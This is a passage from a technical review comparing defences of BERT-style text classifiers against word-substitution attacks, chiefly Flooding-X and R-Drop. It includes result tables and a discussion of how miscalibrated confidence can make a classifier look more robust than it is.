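| AG News | 20.5% | 37.2% | 32.3% | 38.8% | 42.4% |
| IMDB | 24.5% | 26.3% | 29.5% | 39.5% | 40.5% |
| QNLI | 5.3% | 28.1% | 23.3% | 24.8% | 27.9% |
| MRPC | 6.4% | 6.9% | 8.2% | 15.9% | 19.9% |

Flooding-X had the highest accuracy in 12 of the 15 combinations of dataset and attack, and PGD had the highest in the other three. PGD led by 0.2 percentage points on QNLI under TextFooler, 4.3 points on QNLI under TextBugger (33.8% against 29.5%) and 5.4 points on AG News under BERT-Attack (32.8% against 27.4%). QNLI and AG News had the largest training sets, with 105,000 and 120,000 examples. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' observation that flooding helps more on small datasets with short texts, which BERT memorises more easily.

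Flooding-X's 8.5-point lead over plain flooding on SST-2 is odd, because both use the same training objective and the rule only picks the flood level. A search in steps of 0.01 should have come close to any level the rule could pick, unless accuracy under attack changes sharply between levels less than 0.01 apart or varies a lot between runs with the same settings. In either case, a developer could not count on getting 34.9% again.

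Some of Liu and colleagues' accuracies on unaltered text also look high. They report 95.0% for BERT on IMDB and 97.5% with Flooding-X. BERT scored 90.9% in the TextFooler study, and in a later re-test it scored 92.05% without a defence and 92.35% with Flooding-X.

Flooding clearly takes less computation than adversarial training. Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, count T + 1 backward passes per example for PGD with T steps, so five-step PGD needs six, compared with one for flooding. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, one epoch on SST-2 took 260 seconds with ordinary fine-tuning, 272 with flooding, 1,041 with FreeLB and 1,305 with PGD. On IMDB, the times in the same order were 1,059, 1,087, 4,457 and 5,664 seconds. Liu and colleagues give no separate figure for the time spent calculating gradient accordance or trying several flood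 levels within its range.

### The 2025 benchmark

Wang and Lin included Flooding-X in their benchmark and judged it much less favourably. They compared seven existing defences and one of their own. Three of the seven are forms of adversarial training: PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT, which records damaging shifts for each word and starts its search from them. Two use label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability such as 0.9 for the correct label instead of 1. Flooding-X is the sixth. The seventh, TTSO, divides the class scores by a temperature of 10 during training, and Wang and Lin's own TTSO++ adjusts that temperature for each example. They attacked every model with the default versions of TextFooler and TextBugger in TextAttack, the software library that Liu and colleagues also used.

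They ran the defences on BERT, on its relatives RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and on BGE-M3, a newer and larger model that produces text vectors. The accuracies under attack on SST-2 for the first three were:

| Defence | BERT, TextFooler | BERT, TextBugger | RoBERTa, TextFooler | RoBERTa, TextBugger | DeBERTa, TextFooler | DeBERTa, TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.59% | 28.08% | 7.80% | 31.52% | 8.57% | 39.65% |
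| PGD | 8.73% | 34.27% | 8.79% | 34.21% | 8.73% | 38.88% |
| FreeLB | 8.57% | 31.80% | 6.43% | 36.90% | 10.32% | 44.10% |
| TAVAT | 10.71% | 34.32% | 9.23% | 37.40% | 11.04% | 47.01% |
| Flooding-X | 11.64% | 30.37% | 5.44% | 29.65% | 7.36% | 31.74% |
| Label smoothing | 12.25% | 39.21% | 11.64% | 44.81% | 22.24% | 54.48% |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 15.54% | 39.37% | 23.50% | 52.50% | 15.76% | 52.22% |
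| TTSO | 41.63% | 50.85% | 45.63% | 56.84% | 55.02% | 65.84% |
| TTSO++ | 43.27% | 53.27% | 48.93% | 59.91% | 56.07% | 66.23% |

The two temperature methods are far ahead of the other methods, though some of their lead may come from distorted confidence that hinders the attack programs' search. Flooding-X raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.59% to 11.64%, a larger gain than from any of the three forms of adversarial training, but it lowered RoBERTa's from 7.80% to 5.44%. Its worst result was on DeBERTa under TextBugger, where accuracy fell by almost eight points.

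Wang and Lin conclude that Flooding-X consistently does worse than the other defences. Their results are more varied than that. The benchmark covers three more classification datasets: MR, MRPC and SciTail, in which the model decides whether one sentence about science follows from another. The next table gives the change in accuracy under attack, in percentage points, from no defence to Flooding-X:

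| Dataset | Attack | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | BGE-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | TextFooler | +5.05 | −2.36 | −1.21 | −2.09 |
| SST-2 | TextBugger | +2.29 | −1.87 | −7.91 | −3.57 |
| MR | TextFooler | +1.50 | +1.04 | −3.28 | −0.94 |
| MR | TextBugger | +4.22 | −0.75 | +1.22 | +0.19 |
| MRPC | TextFooler | +5.16 | −1.34 | +0.34 | 0.00 |
| MRPC | TextBugger | +4.63 | −1.16 | +0.34 | +0.41 |
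| SciTail | TextFooler | +5.17 | +0.52 | −0.76 | +3.95 |
| SciTail | TextBugger | +3.06 | −2.68 | −1.60 | +3.30 |

Flooding-X helped BERT in all eight comparisons, by 3.9 points on average. FreeLB's average gain on BERT was 4.4 points and PGD's was 6.5, with two to ten times the training time. On RoBERTa, Flooding-X hurt more often than it helped, but PGD's average gain was only 0.9 points. In two commonsense reasoning tests with RoBERTa, Flooding-X left accuracy under TextFooler unchanged in one and lowered it by 0.8 points in the other.

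In later testing, Flooding-X lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 91.54% to 89.84% on SST-2, by 1.7 points on MRPC and by 1.2 points on SciTail, with no change on MR. Liu and colleagues had originally reported accuracy on unaltered text at least as good as BERT's on all five datasets.

Wang and Lin suggest that a floor under the loss keeps the model from learning fine distinctions, and that flooding fails because it treats all examples alike. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with their own results, because label smoothing also treats all examples alike and keeps the model from becoming certain, yet it improved accuracy on SST-2 for every model and attack they tried.

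### Ten epochs or four

For SST-2, Liu and colleagues trained on about 67,000 sentences for ten epochs and kept the last version of the model. Wang and Lin trained on 6,920 sentences for four epochs and chose the learning rate that gave the best accuracy on validation data. Each model in the original study therefore processed about 24 times as many sentences during training, counting repeats.

This matters because flooding does nothing until the training loss reaches the flood level. In Liu and colleagues' curves for SST-2, accuracy under attack began to climb steeply only from the seventh epoch. They attribute the climb to the loss of most batches falling below the flood level, which made the program reverse its steps much more often. A run of four epochs may end before that stage. Wang and Lin do not state their flood level, so readers cannot tell how often their models reached it.

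Some of their results still suggest that flooding was active. If the loss never falls to the flood level, training with Flooding-X is identical to ordinary training, and the two models should differ only by chance. But under the TextBugger attack, DeBERTa classified 144 fewer of the 1,821 SST-2 sentences correctly with Flooding-X than without it. Either flooding had an effect in that run, or results vary so much by chance that single runs can't show whether it had one.

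Training set size is probably not the main explanation. Liu and colleagues themselves say that a smaller set should favour flooding. On MRPC, both studies used about 3,700 training pairs, and Flooding-X roughly tripled BERT's accuracy under TextFooler in both, from 6.4% to 19.9% in the original and from 2.32% to 7.48% in the benchmark. The benchmark's gain is smaller in percentage points mostly because its undefended model started lower.

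Repeating the SST-2 test with ten epochs, several runs and an attack after each epoch would take fairly little compute. If the gains appear late, the original result is still valid but less useful in practice than it looks, because a developer who selects models by their accuracy on unaltered validation texts has no reason to keep training to the seventh epoch.

### Gains for BERT, little for RoBERTa

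Islam, Serra and Jajodia (2024), in *GenFighter*, tested Flooding-X as a rival to a defence of their own and also found that it helped BERT more than RoBERTa. Under TextFooler, they measured these accuracies:

| Dataset | BERT | BERT with Flooding-X | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with Flooding-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 26.3% | 32.0% | 33.6% | 35.7% |
| AG News | 46.7% | 56.1% | 49.6% | 49.5% |
| IMDB | 8.8% | 31.9% | 8.6% | 22.0% |

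With BERT, Flooding-X also helped on every dataset against the other two attack programs tested, BERT-Attack and PWWS, which takes its replacement words from a thesaurus. With RoBERTa, Flooding-X made almost no difference on AG News under any attack, and it lowered accuracy on SST-2 under BERT-Attack from 25.9% to 19.7%. The SST-2 training set had 6,920 sentences, as in Wang and Lin's benchmark, so a small training set does not prevent Flooding-X from helping BERT.

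Both models gained a lot on IMDB, while BERT gained least on SST-2, by far the smallest of the three datasets. These results do not fit the view, shared by Islam and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, that flooding works mainly on small datasets. Text length may play a part, since a whole film review gives the model more evidence to use when some words are changed.

I would treat these figures with some caution. The undefended BERT kept 46.7% accuracy under attack on AG News, compared with 20.5% in the original study and 12.5% in the TextFooler paper, so the attacks were probably weaker. At least one of the other defences, RoBERTa with FreeLB++, also failed to train properly and classified only 33.37% of unaltered AG News texts correctly.

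### Flooding combined with adversarial training

Wang and Lin call flooding ineffective and cite *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhu and Rao, 2023), which supports this for flooding on its own. Zhu and Rao fine-tuned BERT on the large version of SST-2, with 67,349 sentences, using flood levels from Liu and colleagues. Accuracy under TextFooler was 7.00% without flooding, and 4.93%, 7.49% and 4.13% with flood levels of 0.0125, 0.025 and 0.05. The one improvement amounts to about four of the 872 test sentences. Zhu and Rao note that their results contradict the original claim.

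This re-test is the strongest evidence against Flooding-X because it used BERT and as much training data as the original. However, Zhu and Rao ran each flooding level only once and do not give the number of epochs. Their highest level, 0.05, corresponds to a probability of about 0.95 for the correct label, so they did not test strong flooding without adversarial training.

Zhu and Rao mainly study a different use of flooding, as an addition to adversarial training. They trained BERT on SST-2 for up to 100 epochs with FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT, which adds penalties on the information carried by the model's internal vectors. With all three, the loss on shifted training vectors quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on shifted test vectors kept rising. They call this robust overfitting. When they attacked the training set again with fresh shifts of the same strength, the FreeLB and TAVAT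 models still classified nearly all of it correctly. But accuracy dropped once the attack took more steps than in training, apparently because the models had memorised one kind of attack on one set of sentences.

Increasing dropout and penalising large parameters did little against this, but flooding worked much better. With a flood level of 0.1, the loss on shifted test vectors stayed low instead of rising, and accuracy on them improved. At higher flood levels, the models also stopped fitting all of the shifted training examples, as expected if flooding prevents memorisation. In tests with FreeLB, a flood level of 0.2 gave the lowest loss.

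Those attacks moved the word vectors directly. Against TextFooler, which has to use real words, the benefit was smaller and less regular:

| Adversarial training | BERT on SST-2 | With flooding | DeBERTa on AG News | With flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | 8.94% | 11.93% | 26.00% | 26.60% |
| TAVAT | 14.56% | 11.24% | 25.60% | 21.10% |
| InfoBERT | 6.31% | 6.77% | 27.50% | 29.50% |

Flooding helped FreeLB and InfoBERT on both datasets and hurt TAVAT on both. TAVAT without flooding had the best result on SST-2. Zhu and Rao have no firm explanation for the TAVAT results. They point out that a model can become robust to shifted vectors without becoming equally robust to replaced words, and they leave the question to later work.

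## R-Drop: making two dropout passes agree

Like flooding, R-Drop changes only the loss, not the training texts. Each training step runs every text through the model twice with dropout on and adds a penalty when the two predictions differ. Penalising such disagreement is called consistency regularisation. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021) proposed the method in *R-Drop* as a general remedy for overfitting. They tested it on translation, summarisation, language modelling, text classification and images, but not against attacks or on altered inputs.

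### Thinned networks in training, the whole network in use

Dropout removes some of the network's internal values in each training pass, so training uses thinned networks while prediction uses the whole one. Scaling up the remaining values during training keeps their average size the same, but the average loss of the thinned networks still differs from the loss of the whole one.

Suppose a two-class model scores the correct label 2 points higher than the other, and this margin comes from a single internal value. Without dropout, the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.88, so its loss is 0.127. With a dropout rate of one half, the value is zero in half of the passes and doubled in the rest, so the margin is either 0 or 4. The corresponding losses are 0.693 and 0.018, which average 0.356. Training minimizes this average, which differs from the loss of the full network that the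 user runs.

The mismatch nearly disappears if the same margin comes in equal parts from 100 internal values. Dropout removes about half of them and doubles the others, so the margin stays close to 2. The thinned networks then have an average loss of about 0.129, and any two of them give nearly the same prediction. R-Drop pushes the model towards this kind of agreement.

### The loss, with a worked example

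R-Drop measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of class probabilities P and Q,

D(P‖Q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

This is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It grows without limit as some q_k approaches zero while p_k does not. D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ, so R-Drop averages them. For a text with correct label y, the loss is

L = −log p_y − log q_y + (α/2)[D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P)]

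where the developer chooses the weight α.

Suppose α = 1, the first pass gives (0.9, 0.1) and the second gives (0.7, 0.3), with the correct label first. The likelihood terms are 0.105 and 0.357, which sum to 0.462. The two divergences are 0.116 and 0.154, which average 0.135, so the loss is 0.597. If both passes had given the correct label a probability of 0.794, the likelihood terms would still have summed to 0.462, but the penalty would have been zero.

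In this example, the penalty reverses the direction of training for one of the passes. The margin between the two scores is 2.20 in the first pass and 0.85 in the second. Without the penalty, the slopes of the loss with respect to these margins are −0.10 and −0.30, so training raises both margins. With the penalty, the slopes are +0.06 and −0.54, so training slightly lowers the larger margin and raises the smaller one almost twice as strongly as before. Flooding also reverses some steps, but it does so whenever the loss is low, even if repeated passes agree.

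The penalty does not use the label. If the first class is correct, two passes that both give (0.1, 0.9) are wrong but incur no penalty, so only the likelihood terms push the model towards the right answer.

The algorithm needs few changes to an ordinary training program:

1. Take a batch of texts and append a second copy of it.
2. Run the doubled batch through the network with dropout on. Each copy of a text gets its own random dropout pattern, which produces two predictions per text.
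3. Compute the two likelihood terms and the KL penalty for each text.
4. Update the parameters using the gradients from both copies.

After training, the model makes one pass per text with dropout off, so R-Drop adds no cost in use.

### A bound for a linear model

Liang and colleagues prove that agreement between thinned networks limits their mismatch with the whole one. Let ε be an upper limit on the KL divergence between two randomly thinned networks, averaged over dropout patterns and training examples. Then

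|L(w) − E_ξ L(w, ξ)| ≤ c√ε

Here L(w) is the training loss of the whole network with parameters w, and E_ξ L(w, ξ) is the average loss over random dropout patterns ξ. The constant c depends on how sharply the softmax responds to its inputs. Because of the square root, halving the bound requires reducing ε to a quarter of its value.

The result covers only a linear model, with one layer of weights followed by normalisation and softmax. In the proof, dropout acts on the class scores themselves, so two thinned outputs can be close only if the scores are small. In the single-value example above, reducing the margin from 2 to 0.2 shrinks the mismatch from 0.229 to 0.005, but it also lowers the whole network's probability for the correct label from 0.88 to 0.55. A deep network such as BERT can avoid this loss of confidence by spreading its evidence over many values, but the proof does not cover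 that case.

### Results on unaltered text

For classification, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base and the 24-layer RoBERTa-large on eight GLUE tasks. They chose α separately for each task from 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. The scores are correlations for CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and for STS-B, where it rates how similar two sentences are. The other six scores are accuracies.

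| Task | BERT-base | With R-Drop | RoBERTa-large | With R-Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.8 | 85.5 | 90.2 | 90.9 |
| MRPC | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| QNLI | 90.8 | 92.0 | 94.7 | 95.2 |
| QQP | 91.0 | 91.4 | 92.2 | 92.5 |
| RTE | 68.2 | 71.1 | 86.6 | 88.4 |
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 93.0 | 96.4 | 96.9 |
| STS-B | 89.3 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| CoLA | 62.3 | 62.6 | 68.0 | 70.0 |
| Average | 82.85 | 84.06 | 88.93 | 89.73 |

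R-Drop improved every score. The largest accuracy gains were on RTE, a task with little training data in which the model decides whether one text follows from another. On SST-2, R-Drop helped BERT classify about five more of the 872 sentences correctly. Liang and colleagues also compared runs with different random seeds and found consistent improvements. But the scores come from GLUE's development sets, and if those sets also guided the choice of α, the gains are probably slightly too high.

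A poorly chosen α can make R-Drop worse than ordinary fine-tuning. On MNLI, a larger three-class version of RTE's task, BERT scored 84.48% with α = 0.5 but 83.44% with α = 1.0, which is below its score without R-Drop. On MRPC, α = 0.1 was too low and also left BERT below its score without R-Drop. Setting α = 0.5 beat ordinary fine-tuning on all four tasks where Liang and colleagues report this comparison.

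Other groups have found smaller gains. *Quantum-Inspired Fidelity-based Divergence* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested R-Drop on five of the same tasks. BERT's average rose by 0.7 points, from 77.3 to 78.0, compared with 1.2 points on those tasks in the original study. Its score on RTE did not improve. RoBERTa-large gained 0.7 points and ELECTRA-large, another pre-trained model, gained 0.3. In *HIT at SemEval-2022 Task 2* (2022), an entry in a competition on detecting idioms, R-Drop beat the baseline by 2.17 points and adversarial training by 0.56 in the zero-shot test. In the one-shot test, its leads were 1.07 and 0.44. All these tests used unaltered text, so the comparison with adversarial training concerns generalisation, not resistance to attacks.

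### The penalty, the doubled batch and the cost

R-Drop puts twice as many examples into each training step, so its gains could come partly from the larger batch. Liang and colleagues tested this on German-to-English translation, measuring quality in BLEU, which scores the overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. The ordinary model scored 34.64 and R-Drop scored 37.25. Doubling the batch with different sentences gave 34.93, as did keeping both copies of each sentence but removing the KL penalty. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the KL penalty.

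A third pass per sentence raised the score only to 37.30. Applying R-Drop every second, fifth or tenth step saved time, but the model overfitted and ended up worse. Combining the predictions of six separately trained ordinary models gave a score of 36.92, still below that of a single model with R-Drop.

A training step with R-Drop took about 10 milliseconds, compared with 9 for ordinary training on a doubled batch. Liang and colleagues call the difference negligible, but this comparison leaves out the time added by doubling the batch. In a fairer test, R-Drop trained on half as many different sentences per step as ordinary training. It was slightly behind after an hour, at 33.61 against 34.18, but led by 34.91 to 34.54 after 90 minutes and reached 36.39 after five hours. For a classifier, R-Drop should roughly double the training time per epoch, which is less than the multiples of 2.6 and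 6.3 that Wang and Lin measured for FreeLB and PGD.

These controls may not carry over fully to BERT. The translation model started from random parameters and used a dropout rate of 0.3 and α = 5, whereas the classifiers started from pre-trained models and used a rate of 0.1 and α of at most 1.

### Other ways to measure disagreement

Two earlier methods also penalised the inconsistency that dropout causes, but they measured it between hidden states, the vectors inside the network. Expectation-linear dropout (ELD) penalises the distance between the hidden states of a thinned network, which has some units dropped, and those of the whole network, and it sends gradients only through the thinned one. Fraternal dropout (FD) compares two thinned networks, as R-Drop does.

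Liang and colleagues object that such distances do not correspond well to differences in the predicted probabilities. For example, class-score margins of 2.20 and 0.85 are 1.35 apart and correspond to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. Margins of 6.91 and 5.56 are also 1.35 apart but correspond to 0.999 and 0.996. A distance penalty is the same for both pairs, while the KL penalty is about 70 times larger for the first pair, where the prediction is less certain.

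In their comparison, the translation score rose from 34.78 to 35.04 with FD and to 37.25 with R-Drop. Image classification accuracy rose from 77.1% to 77.6% with FD and to 78.1% with R-Drop. They did not run ELD, because earlier work had already reported that FD did better.

Running the whole network twice is not always necessary. In *Self-Knowledge Distillation via Dropout*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) applied dropout only to the final feature vector, so the two predictions share all the computation before the last layer. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 photographs rose from 74.8% to 77.0%. They also report better calibration and adversarial robustness, but their experiments used images, not text.

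Peng and colleagues kept R-Drop's two passes and replaced the KL divergence. They object that it becomes infinite when one prediction gives zero probability to a class that the other considers possible. Their variant, QR-Drop, uses

F = (Σ_k √(p_k q_k))², with penalty −F log F

The fidelity F is 1 when the two predictions match and 0 when no class has nonzero probability in both. For the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), F is 0.935 and the penalty is 0.063.

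The penalty is zero when the two passes agree completely, but also when they contradict each other completely. If one pass gives (0.999, 0.001) and the other gives (0.001, 0.999), F is 0.004 and the penalty is only 0.022, which is less than the penalty for the mild disagreement above. The KL penalty for the same two predictions is 6.9. When F is below 0.37, reducing the penalty pushes the predictions further apart.

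Two passes of a fine-tuned model rarely differ that much, so the flaw may have little effect in practice. When P and Q are close, −F log F is about half the averaged KL divergence, so QR-Drop is nearly the same as R-Drop with half the α. The two methods also score similarly. With BERT, QR-Drop averaged 78.5 and R-Drop 78.0, and most of the difference came from RTE. With ELECTRA-large, the published averages are 87.0 for QR-Drop and 86.9 for R-Drop, but averaging the five published scores for each method gives 86.92 for QR-Drop and 86.96 for R-Drop.

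### Two passes over the same words

R-Drop's two passes always start from the same text. At the usual rate of 0.1, dropout zeroes about 77 of the 768 values in a BERT word vector and keeps the rest. An attacker who substitutes a synonym makes a very different change, because the new word changes the whole vector and everything that later layers compute from it.

A model can therefore satisfy R-Drop without becoming robust to changed words. Its prediction might depend on 100 internal values that all derive from the word "terrible". Dropout would almost never remove all of them at once, so the two passes would agree. But TextFooler would identify "terrible" as important to the prediction and replace it, which could change all 100 values.

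Other forms of consistency regularisation change the input between the two predictions. In *Comparing effectiveness of regularization methods on text classification*, Lee, Yim and colleagues (2024) test an older method, the Pi model. It penalises the squared difference between predictions under two random perturbations, which may be different dropout patterns or changes to the input. To change the input, they replaced words with an "unknown" symbol or switched the word order. They call the effect of these changes trivial, but they measured accuracy on unaltered texts, so the changes might still have helped against attacks.

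They also tested virtual adversarial training, which searches for a damaging change instead of drawing one at random. If e stands for a text's word vectors and f for the model's predicted probabilities, the penalty is approximately

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of D( f(e) ‖ f(e + δ) )

where r limits the size of the shift δ. R-Drop would leave e alone and compare two dropout patterns. Like R-Drop's penalty, this one needs no label, but it directly discourages the model from changing its prediction when the word vectors change. SMART, a form of adversarial training for pre-trained language models, likewise uses a penalty that makes predictions smoother. A shifted vector may still not correspond to any real word, the same weakness that limits PGD and FreeLB.

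Dropout can interfere with such a search because, if the dropout pattern changes at every step, the steps search for shifts that damage different thinned networks. *FreeLB* (2019) therefore recommends keeping one dropout pattern for all steps. FreeLB varies the word vectors and holds the dropout pattern fixed, while R-Drop does the opposite.

Some methods combine the two ideas. *R-AT* (Ni, Li and Kao, 2022) requires thinned networks to agree on adversarial examples, so the dropout penalty applies to altered inputs. *Adversarial Dropout for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) instead picks dropout patterns that cause mistakes, which makes it harder for the thinned networks to agree but leaves the text unchanged. In the same paper, a model that also trained on shifted word vectors performed well on IMDB.

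### R-Drop on adversarial texts

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *ROSE*, tested R-Drop on AdvGLUE, a collection of altered GLUE texts. Its creators had used 14 attack methods to produce the texts and human annotators to select reliable ones. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on ordinary GLUE data and averaged five runs per method. These are the accuracies on AdvGLUE, with the plain average of the four tasks in the last column:

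| Model | Training | SST-2 | RTE | QNLI | QQP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | Ordinary | 24.05% | 28.15% | 27.43% | 19.49% | 24.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | R-Drop | 27.84% | 31.36% | 28.92% | 37.44% | 31.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | SMART | 35.95% | 24.44% | 34.29% | 46.58% | 35.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | FreeLB | 35.81% | 32.10% | 36.22% | 44.10% | 37.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | Ordinary | 56.08% | 61.73% | 63.38% | 40.60% | 55.4% |
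| RoBERTa-large | R-Drop | 53.38% | 66.67% | 55.95% | 44.80% | 55.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | SMART | 59.12% | 69.14% | 61.04% | 50.85% | 60.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | FreeLB | 59.32% | 66.91% | 62.30% | 48.21% | 59.2% |

R-Drop helped RoBERTa-base on all four tasks, although about two thirds of the total gain came from QQP. With RoBERTa-large, it helped on two tasks and hurt on two, and the average barely changed. SMART and FreeLB, which change the input vectors during training, beat R-Drop by about four to six points on average.

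The results for RoBERTa-large also show that R-Drop can raise accuracy on unaltered texts while lowering it on altered ones. On SST-2, accuracy rose from 96.08% to 96.59% on unaltered sentences and fell by 2.7 points on AdvGLUE. On QNLI, it rose by 0.4 points on unaltered texts and fell by 7.4 points on AdvGLUE.

Jiang and colleagues avoided live attack programs because these often produce invalid or ambiguous texts. A fixed test set has a different weakness, because nobody searches for the particular words each new model depends on. All four tasks have two classes, so random guessing would score about 50%, well above every average for RoBERTa-base in the table. The test set evidently contains many texts that fool models of this kind, so a model that makes different mistakes can score higher without being harder to attack.

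Their own method, ROSE, uses dropout disagreement differently. One version computes the KL divergence between two dropout passes and finds the parameters it is most sensitive to. It freezes those parameters for that step and updates the others with only the ordinary classification loss. This version averaged 40.4% on AdvGLUE with RoBERTa-base and 63.2% with RoBERTa-large, well above R-Drop and above SMART and FreeLB.

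When Jiang and colleagues combined this selection with R-Drop's loss, the averages were 37.7% and 58.6%, better than with R-Drop alone but worse than with the selection alone. Using disagreement between dropout passes to find fragile parameters may therefore be more useful than minimising it. The evidence is limited, though, because they searched over ten learning rates and nine thresholds for ROSE and reported all their results on development sets.

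## How miscalibrated confidence can look like robustness

Flooding and R-Drop both change how confident a classifier is, and the standard attack programs use that confidence to guide their search. If the probability of the correct label barely moves whichever words a program changes, the search may miss a change that would have flipped the label. Accuracy under attack then rises, even though the label is as easy to flip as before.

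### The same scores at different temperatures

The softmax temperature T is a number that divides the class scores, or logits, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Ordinary softmax has a temperature of T = 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together, and a lower one pushes them towards 0 and 1. Dividing the scores by T doesn't change which one is highest, so the predicted label is the same at every temperature.

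Suppose a two-class model gives a text the scores 6 and 2, and one replaced word changes them to 5 and 3. The model predicts the first class both times, with these probabilities:

| Temperature | Original text | After the replacement | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000000000 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.049 |

With two classes, the temperature also cannot change which of two altered texts has the lower confidence, because the probability depends only on the margin between the scores. In exact arithmetic, an attack that only compares probabilities would therefore make the same choices at any temperature. But computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which are about 0.00000006 apart just below 1, so both probabilities in the top row round to exactly 1 and the drop disappears. Rounding is probably a large part of why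 extreme confidence obstructs attacks on two-class models. With three or more classes, the temperature can also change which text has the lower confidence.

### Recalibrating before the attack

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured how large this effect can be in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. Their main experiments tested DeBERTa on film-review sentences from MR against four attack programs. TextFooler, PWWS and BAE replace words, and DeepWordBug misspells them.

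In one experiment, changing only the temperature of a trained model raised its average confidence on unaltered sentences from 97.08% to 99.98% and its accuracy under TextFooler from 17.82% to 54.35%. The model still gave every possible text the same label as before, so it had not become more robust.

Developers can also produce such a model by accident. DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training that had shown promising results on images, includes gradient normalisation, which rescales every gradient to the same length before the update. Adding this step to ordinary training raised average confidence to 99.96% and accuracy under TextFooler to 47.22%.

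To separate real gains from apparent ones, Raina and colleagues recalibrated each model before attacking it. They chose the temperature that gave the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled validation texts, ran the attack on the rescaled model, and then gave the altered texts to the original model. Any text that fools the rescaled model also fools the original, because the two always predict the same label. These are the accuracies under attack before and after recalibration:

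| Training | TextFooler, before | TextFooler, after | DeepWordBug, before | DeepWordBug, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.82% | 17.80% | 20.11% | 20.05% |
| Ordinary, temperature lowered after training | 54.35% | 17.82% | 65.60% | 21.64% |
| Ordinary with gradient normalisation | 47.22% | 18.79% | 59.10% | 21.11% |
| DDi-AT | 56.54% | 18.36% | 66.73% | 22.89% |
| PGD with gradient normalisation | 58.02% | 17.73% | 67.02% | 25.74% |
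| PGD | 19.92% | 19.90% | 26.05% | 26.10% |
| FreeLB | 19.51% | 19.50% | 24.52% | 24.54% |

Under TextFooler, DDi-AT's lead over ordinary training shrank from 38.7 points to about half a point. PGD and FreeLB without gradient normalisation kept their small gains, so extreme confidence does not explain those.

Raina and colleagues report a similar collapse for ASCC, which restricts the shifted vectors to mixtures of a word's synonyms. However, the accuracies for ASCC with gradient normalisation after recalibration match those for ASCC without gradient normalisation before recalibration, to two decimal places under all four attacks. Two separately trained sets of models would be unlikely to produce identical results, so the same figures may have been reported for both.

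Skipping recalibration can also lead a developer to choose the worse of two models. During training, DDi-AT searches for damaging shifts in several steps. The model trained with three steps had 61.07% accuracy under PWWS before recalibration and 23.08% after. The model trained with seven steps had 40.06% before and 31.21% after, so it was more robust despite its lower uncorrected score.

Very low confidence also obstructs attacks, though less consistently. Raina and colleagues raised the temperature until average confidence on the film reviews was 50.00007%, barely above the minimum for two classes, but accuracy under TextFooler rose by only 3 points. On AG News, which has four classes, raising the temperature increased accuracy under attack by 27.5 points, from 31.63% to 59.17%.

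On the film reviews, the usual recalibration failed for the underconfident model. Average confidence was still 50.00004% afterwards, and accuracy under DeepWordBug fell only slightly, from 32.18% to 31.52%. Accuracy dropped to 21.98% only when Raina and colleagues chose the temperature based on how well an attack worked on validation texts. Evaluators therefore need to check that recalibration has corrected the confidence before they trust the result.

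### Transferred attacks

Evaluators can also check a defence with a transferred attack, in which they find altered texts that fool an ordinary model and give them to the defended one. The defended model's confidence then has no influence on the search. When Raina and colleagues tried this on DDi-AT, its accuracy was 52.47% on texts that TextFooler had produced against an ordinary model. This was only 4 points lower than under a direct attack and far above the 18.36% after recalibration.

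High accuracy under a transferred attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the changes target another model's weaknesses. Comparing it with accuracy under a direct attack can still reveal a problem, since a direct attack can adapt to the defended model and should normally do more damage. For DDi-AT, the transferred texts did more damage with three of the four attack programs. With DeepWordBug, accuracy was 48.53% on transferred texts and 66.73% under direct attack, a strong sign that something was obstructing the direct search.

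### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also used temperature as a defence, dividing the class scores by a large number (the temperature) during training. For a model to give the correct one of two labels a probability of 0.9, the two scores must differ by 2.2 at temperature 1 and by 439 at temperature 200, so training at a high temperature drives the scores far apart. If the developer then returns the temperature to 1, the model is extremely overconfident, and its accuracy under attack is weak evidence of robustness unless it is recalibrated.

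Some gain remained after recalibration. On the film reviews, training at temperature 200 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.79% to 26.83% and under DeepWordBug from 21.11% to 35.18%, while clean accuracy fell by one point. The TextFooler gain is uncertain because the standard deviation over three runs was 4.6 points. Combining the high temperature with PGD raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.73% to 24.55%, so PGD added nothing to the temperature's effect under that attack.

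The benefit varied widely between datasets. The next table gives recalibrated accuracy under TextFooler at temperature 1 and at whichever higher temperature did best. Choosing that higher temperature by its results on the test texts somewhat overstates the method's benefit.

| Dataset | Temperature 1 | Best higher temperature | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 18.79% | 200 | 26.83% |
| Tweets labelled with six emotions | 6.53% | 200 | 11.82% |
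| CoLA | 5.43% | 10 | 9.17% |
| QNLI | 20.71% | 50 | 23.46% |
| MRPC | 38.83% | 10 | 43.92% |
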